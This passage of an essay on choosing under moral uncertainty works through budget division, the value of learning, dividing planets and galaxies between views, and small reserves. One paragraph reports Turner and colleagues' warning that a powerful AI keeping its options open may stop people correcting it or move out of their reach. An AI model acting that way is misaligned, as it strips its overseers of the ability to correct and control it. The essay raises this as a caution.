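On this scale the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the scale is right, because it makes the weight of a view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always scores 1, then in choices about things of a known size, such as the welfare of one planet, that discovery should have cut the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

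They suggest comparing the views in pairs instead. Any given amount of suffering seems equally bad on the view without limits and the view that limits only goods. Any given positive future seems equally good on the two views with limits. To preserve both equalities, we have to multiply every score on the view without limits by 10,000. On that view, the safety-focused option then scores about 501 and the upside-focused option about 6,000, and their averages across the three views become 167 and 1,667. The upside-focused option is now ten times as good, although the credences haven't changed and safety still scores higher on two of the three views.

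A statistical method gives a third answer by rescaling the views so that each has the same typical spread of values around the average outcome. This means no view has more at stake in general than any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the options then look about equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead.

Their objection to the first scale is strong, but it doesn't show that the pairwise method is right, since that method depends on judging that such different views agree about suffering. They don't draw a firm conclusion, though they think the view without limits should usually count for most when every option is better than extinction. An agent can therefore be quite sure of its credences and still not know which hypothesis to commit to. If it uses the pairwise scale, it accepts a 30 per cent chance of extinction or dystopia, mainly because of a view to which it gives one-third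 credence.

### Learning before choosing

An agent that finds out which hypothesis is right can commit to it and score 1. Without this knowledge, an agent with equal credences can expect at most 0.5 with linear or squared values, so finding out raises its expected score by 0.5. With square-root values, an even split yields 0.707, so finding out adds only 0.293.

| Credence in A | Value of full knowledge, linear or squared values | Value of full knowledge, square-root values |
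|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.293 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.279 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.209 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.094 |

Learning is most valuable to an agent that has no good hedge. With threshold values and equal credences, learning is worth 0.5 if the budget can meet only one of the two minimums, and nothing if it can meet both. The table's columns converge because a confident agent hardly hedges, whatever the shape of its values.

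These figures assume that inquiry uses none of the budget. If it uses a share c, an agent with squared values then scores (1 − c)², which beats the 0.5 from committing at once only if c is below 29 per cent. With linear or square-root values, the agent could spend up to half the budget on inquiry. An agent with squared values gains more from the answer than one with square-root values, but it can spend less of its budget on inquiry, because under increasing returns the last part of the budget produces the most value. If the right hypothesis needs at least 90 per cent of the budget, the agent can spend at most 10 per cent on finding out which hypothesis is right.

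Most evidence is also inconclusive. Suppose a study points to the right hypothesis 70 per cent of the time. At equal credences, it raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.7 with squared values, and from 0.707 to 0.762 with square-root values. If the agent starts with 80 per cent credence in A, the study does not raise expected utility with squared values, because even a result favouring B would leave its credence in A at 63 per cent and it would still commit to A. With square-root values, it would adjust the shares a little and gain about 0.016. An agent that intends to commit should therefore look for evidence strong enough to change which hypothesis it would choose.

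Armstrong's argument for going to an extreme assumes that the robot can't learn anything. Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, wrote that if an agent can gather information about the true reward function, it will almost always do worse by optimising either the most likely function or the average one. Armstrong agreed that an agent in a learning process will go wrong if it acts as though it isn't in one.

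How much an agent loses by ignoring future information depends on whether it can reverse what it does in the meantime. Armstrong's robot can sit in the left-hand square while it waits, and cross over if the answer is the right-hand square. But if the left-hand square were a pit that it couldn't climb out of, jumping in immediately would be worth about 50 in expectation over a run of 100 turns. Waiting outside would be worth about 90 if the answer arrived after 10 turns. The robot should wait unless the answer will take about half the run or longer to arrive.

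Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version of this. In their model, an AI assistant knows only a probability distribution over reward functions until a person tells it the true one at some random time, which the assistant can't bring forward. They show that the value of any way of acting before then is the sum of two parts. One is the reward the assistant collects while it waits, measured by the average of the possible reward functions. The other is its ability to do well afterwards, which they call POWER. They calculate POWER by taking the highest value the assistant could reach from its current state under each reward function and averaging over the distribution.

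If the assistant has the same chance p of hearing the answer at every step, it can treat the problem as an ordinary one with this reward for being in a state:

(1 − p) · (average reward in the state) + p · (average of the best values reachable from it)

When p is high, the assistant should mostly keep its options open. As the expected wait grows without limit, the second part loses its influence and the assistant does best by maximising average reward, which is the case Armstrong describes. If all states offer the same average reward, only the options matter. Turner and colleagues compare this with a taxi driver between fares, who waits within easy reach of many likely customers.

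For an agent with a budget, keeping options open largely means not spending. Suppose the agent provisionally spends 20 per cent of its budget on A and then learns that B is right. Spending the remaining 80 per cent on B yields a value of 0.894 if values follow a square root, but 0.64 if they follow a square. A provisional start therefore loses more value when returns are increasing.

Turner and colleagues warn that keeping options open can be dangerous when the agent is a powerful AI system. If it tries to preserve its own ability to achieve its goals, it may prevent people from correcting it or move out of their reach. The options that matter in that case are people's, and the agent's own are a poor substitute.

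Even when waiting is safe, it delays results. Suppose that the agent must spend its budget all at once, that each year of delay makes results count for 5 per cent less, and that its credences stay equal until it learns which hypothesis is correct. With squared values, waiting beats committing to one hypothesis if the yearly chance of learning this is above about 5 per cent. With square-root values, the agent could hedge immediately, and waiting beats hedging only if that chance is above about 13 per cent.

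Some resources may also disappear while the agent waits. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which star systems belong to whoever reaches them first. An agent that spends a century on moral philosophy before setting out may find that others have taken them all.

Waiting may not produce an answer either. Forethought argues that moral agreement today is little evidence that people would agree after long reflection. Two people who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced AI could let everyone reflect far more and correct their factual mistakes, yet people who start from different intuitions, or prefer different ways of reflecting, might still reach different conclusions. Forethought thinks convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths, though even then people might not act on them.

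A single agent can still reach a conclusion when people disagree. But if a slightly different starting point would have led it to a different one, it is hard to say that it has learned which hypothesis was right. The figures of 0.5 and 0.293 are based on the assumption that one hypothesis was right all along.

### Dividing whole places

Sometimes the agent can act now and still give something to each hypothesis by dividing its resources into larger pieces. Suppose it controls ten planets and has 60 per cent credence in A and 40 per cent in B. A planet is worth 1 under a hypothesis if the agent devotes it entirely to that hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. Splitting every planet 60/40 yields nothing. Giving six whole planets to A and four to B gives each hypothesis the same share of resources, but yields six tenths of the possible value if A is right and four tenths if B is right, so the expected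 utility is 0.52 of the maximum.

That is less than the 0.6 from giving all ten planets to A, because when planets are assigned whole, value is linear in the number each hypothesis receives. Hedging is better if each additional planet matters less than the one before. If value is the square root of the share of planets that a hypothesis receives, seven and three is the best division, and six and four is almost as good. An agent may therefore have very good reasons to divide the planets between hypotheses but no reason to split any single planet.

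The general result behind this is the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved in private correspondence and Ross Starr published in 1969. The theorem is about sets of points. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This differs from a convex function, and hypotheses with convex utility functions tend to give an agent a set of options that is not convex. For one planet, the possible pairs of scores under A and B are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, if the agent splits it, (0, 0). This set is not convex because it lacks (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

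For ten planets, the agent adds up one pair from each, so it can reach (10, 0), (9, 1), (8, 2) and so on down to (0, 10), including the balanced outcome (5, 5). It still can't reach (5.5, 4.5), but the nearest achievable outcome is only 0.71 away, and that distance stays the same with a thousand planets. Starr (2010) summarizes the theorem's significance by saying that the sum of many such sets is approximately convex.

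The precise statement appears in Starr's encyclopedia entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem* (2008). Take m sets of points in a space with N dimensions, and suppose each set fits inside a ball of radius L. Choose any outcome that would be possible if the agent could freely average the options within each set. At most N of the sets then need such averaging, and all the others can use one of their real options. Some outcome that needs no averaging at all lies within a distance of

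L · √n, where n is the smaller of m and N

Here each hypothesis is a dimension and each planet is a set. With two hypotheses, at most two planets would need impossible treatment, however many there are. L is 0.71, so the theorem guarantees an achievable outcome within a distance of 1. That distance is a tenth of the total for ten planets and a thousandth for a thousand planets.

The guarantee weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. With ten planets and twenty equally credible hypotheses, at least ten hypotheses get no planet, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because all ten planets may count as exceptions. The theorem also guarantees only that the gaps become small, not that returns diminish, so the agent still needs another reason to prefer splitting the planets six and four over giving all ten to one hypothesis.

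One such reason is that some places may be worth more under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose five of the ten planets are worth 2 under A and 1 under B, and the other five are worth 1 under A and 2 under B. If the agent uses each planet for the hypothesis under which it is worth more, it achieves 10 out of a possible 15 under both. This beats committing as long as neither credence is above two thirds. Forethought lists several differences of this kind that might persist in an advanced civilisation. Some groups might care especially about our solar system and others not at all. Some might want resources soon, perhaps to help people alive now, while others would be happy to wait.

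### The Milky Way bargain

In one of Forethought's examples, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views, on which a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy humanity can reach. Both groups then have a future close to the best possible by their own standards. The utilitarians lose only one galaxy in about 20 billion.

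A single agent that is unsure between the two views can make the same division without a partner or the unbreakable contracts that Forethought hopes superintelligent AI will make possible. The division scores close to 1 under both views because a very small share is enough under one, and giving up that share lowers the score under the other very little. It is therefore a good choice at almost any credences.

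An agent that divides the galaxies among separate communities may need to worry about threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Forethought thinks that on many views, even a small number of such threats could destroy most of the value of the future if carried out, and that preventing them is worth a considerable sacrifice. A division that otherwise looks excellent could turn out badly if neighbouring communities have incompatible values and no reliable law governs them.

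Neither allocating whole planets nor the Milky Way bargain helps if a hypothesis makes the value of each place depend on all the others. Suppose value under B is the square of the share of all planets devoted to B. Four planets out of ten are then worth 0.16. If B instead requires seven of the ten, four are worth nothing, the same as if the agent had split every planet. The Shapley–Folkman theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies to outcomes that add up across places. According to Starr's entry, economists use it for industries with "bounded increasing returns", and it likewise applies here only if the increasing returns run out within a single place.

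The bargain also fails if, under both views, value increases without limit as the total grows, because giving one view a substantial share then leaves the outcome well short of the other's best future. If value is proportional to the total, dividing the galaxies achieves no more on average than committing them all to one view.

A hypothesis that allows nothing bad to exist anywhere is even harder to satisfy by giving it a territory. Suppose B forbids keeping sentient beings as property, and the planets assigned to A are full of digital servants. Reserving four of the ten planets for B doesn't help, because the outcome scores 0 on B if even one planet goes to A.

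In that case the agent should give B a rule instead of a share of the planets. It can devote all ten planets to A but ban digital servants on every one. If the ban reduces the value under A by a tenth, the agent scores 0.9 under A and 1 under B. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, its expected utility is 0.94. This beats committing to A without the ban unless the credence in A is above 91 per cent.

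Such a rule sacrifices little only if the two hypotheses disagree about something A can do without. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from some environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe however people divided them. A ban on settlement would satisfy those perspectives but leave a total utilitarian with almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that a generally liberal society might ban the most valuable goods of all because they seem unnatural. An agent that gives every hypothesis a veto may well have little left that is worth doing.

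### Keeping a small reserve

The agent may not know whether returns increase or diminish. In the earlier example, A and B were equally credible, and square-root and squared values were equally likely. The best division was then about 95 to 5. The table shows the score averaged over A and B for each shape, and the average of those scores over the two shapes.

| Division between A and B | If values are square roots | If values are squares | Expected utility |
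|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.479 |
| 80/20 | 0.671 | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| 95/5 | 0.599 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| 100/0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Compared with full commitment, reserving 5 per cent for B raises the average score by 0.099 if values are the square roots of the shares and lowers it by 0.048 if they are the squares. The even split raises the score more in the first case but lowers it much more in the second.

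A small reserve gives up little for what it can gain, because the first units a hypothesis receives can be extremely valuable, while the last are never more than moderately valuable. If B has square-root values, 5 per cent of the budget provides 22 per cent of B's full value. Losing that 5 per cent reduces A's value by less than 3 per cent if A's returns diminish and by just under 10 per cent if they increase. Any reserve up to about 23 per cent of the budget does better than full commitment.

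We can also average the two shapes into a single function, ½√x + ½x², which gives the expected value of a share x under either hypothesis. It has diminishing returns up to a quarter of the budget and increasing returns after that, the reverse of an S-shaped curve. An agent facing such a curve should give a little to one hypothesis and nearly everything to the other, because the first and last units add the most value. The expected utilities don't depend on whether the shapes of A and B are correlated, as long as each hypothesis is equally likely to have either shape.

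The best reserve shrinks quickly as the agent becomes more confident in A. At credences of 60 and 40 per cent, it is about 2 per cent of the budget and raises expected utility from 0.6 to 0.613. At 90 and 10 per cent, it is only about 0.05 per cent of the budget and barely raises expected utility. But some hypotheses need only a tiny share. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since a small fraction of cosmic resources could achieve a near-best future on many of these views while taking very little from the others.

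How much to reserve also depends on how the value functions are scaled. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that the exact rate at which returns diminish would be hard to infer, and that if the agent averaged over several candidates, the functions with the slowest diminishing returns would dominate. Armstrong replied that the agent should rescale them. The table does this by setting the value of the full budget to 1 for both shapes. One could equally set the value of the first 1 per cent of the budget to be the same for both, but the full budget would then be worth a thousand times as much under squared values as under square roots, and the best reserve would be less than a ten-millionth of the budget. Scaling by the full budget is reasonable if the agent has some idea of what complete success would be worth but can't say how value accumulates along the way.

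A threshold can make a small reserve worthless. Suppose that, if values are not squared, each hypothesis needs at least 20 per cent of the budget and gains nothing from more. A 5 per cent reserve then achieves nothing under B if there is a threshold, and its overall expected utility is 0.476, lower than that of committing. A 20 per cent reserve meets both minimums and raises expected utility to 0.67. The agent should either reserve enough to reach the minimum or reserve nothing. If both minimums are above half the budget, no reserve can meet both.

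Holding back even a small part of one hypothesis's budget for the other can eliminate all of the first hypothesis's value. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that both hypotheses have square-root values and a 50 per cent chance that both need the entire budget. Committing the whole budget to one hypothesis then has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.354 for an even split. Giving A 95 per cent and the other hypothesis 5 per cent has an expected value of only 0.300, because A fails if it needs the whole budget.
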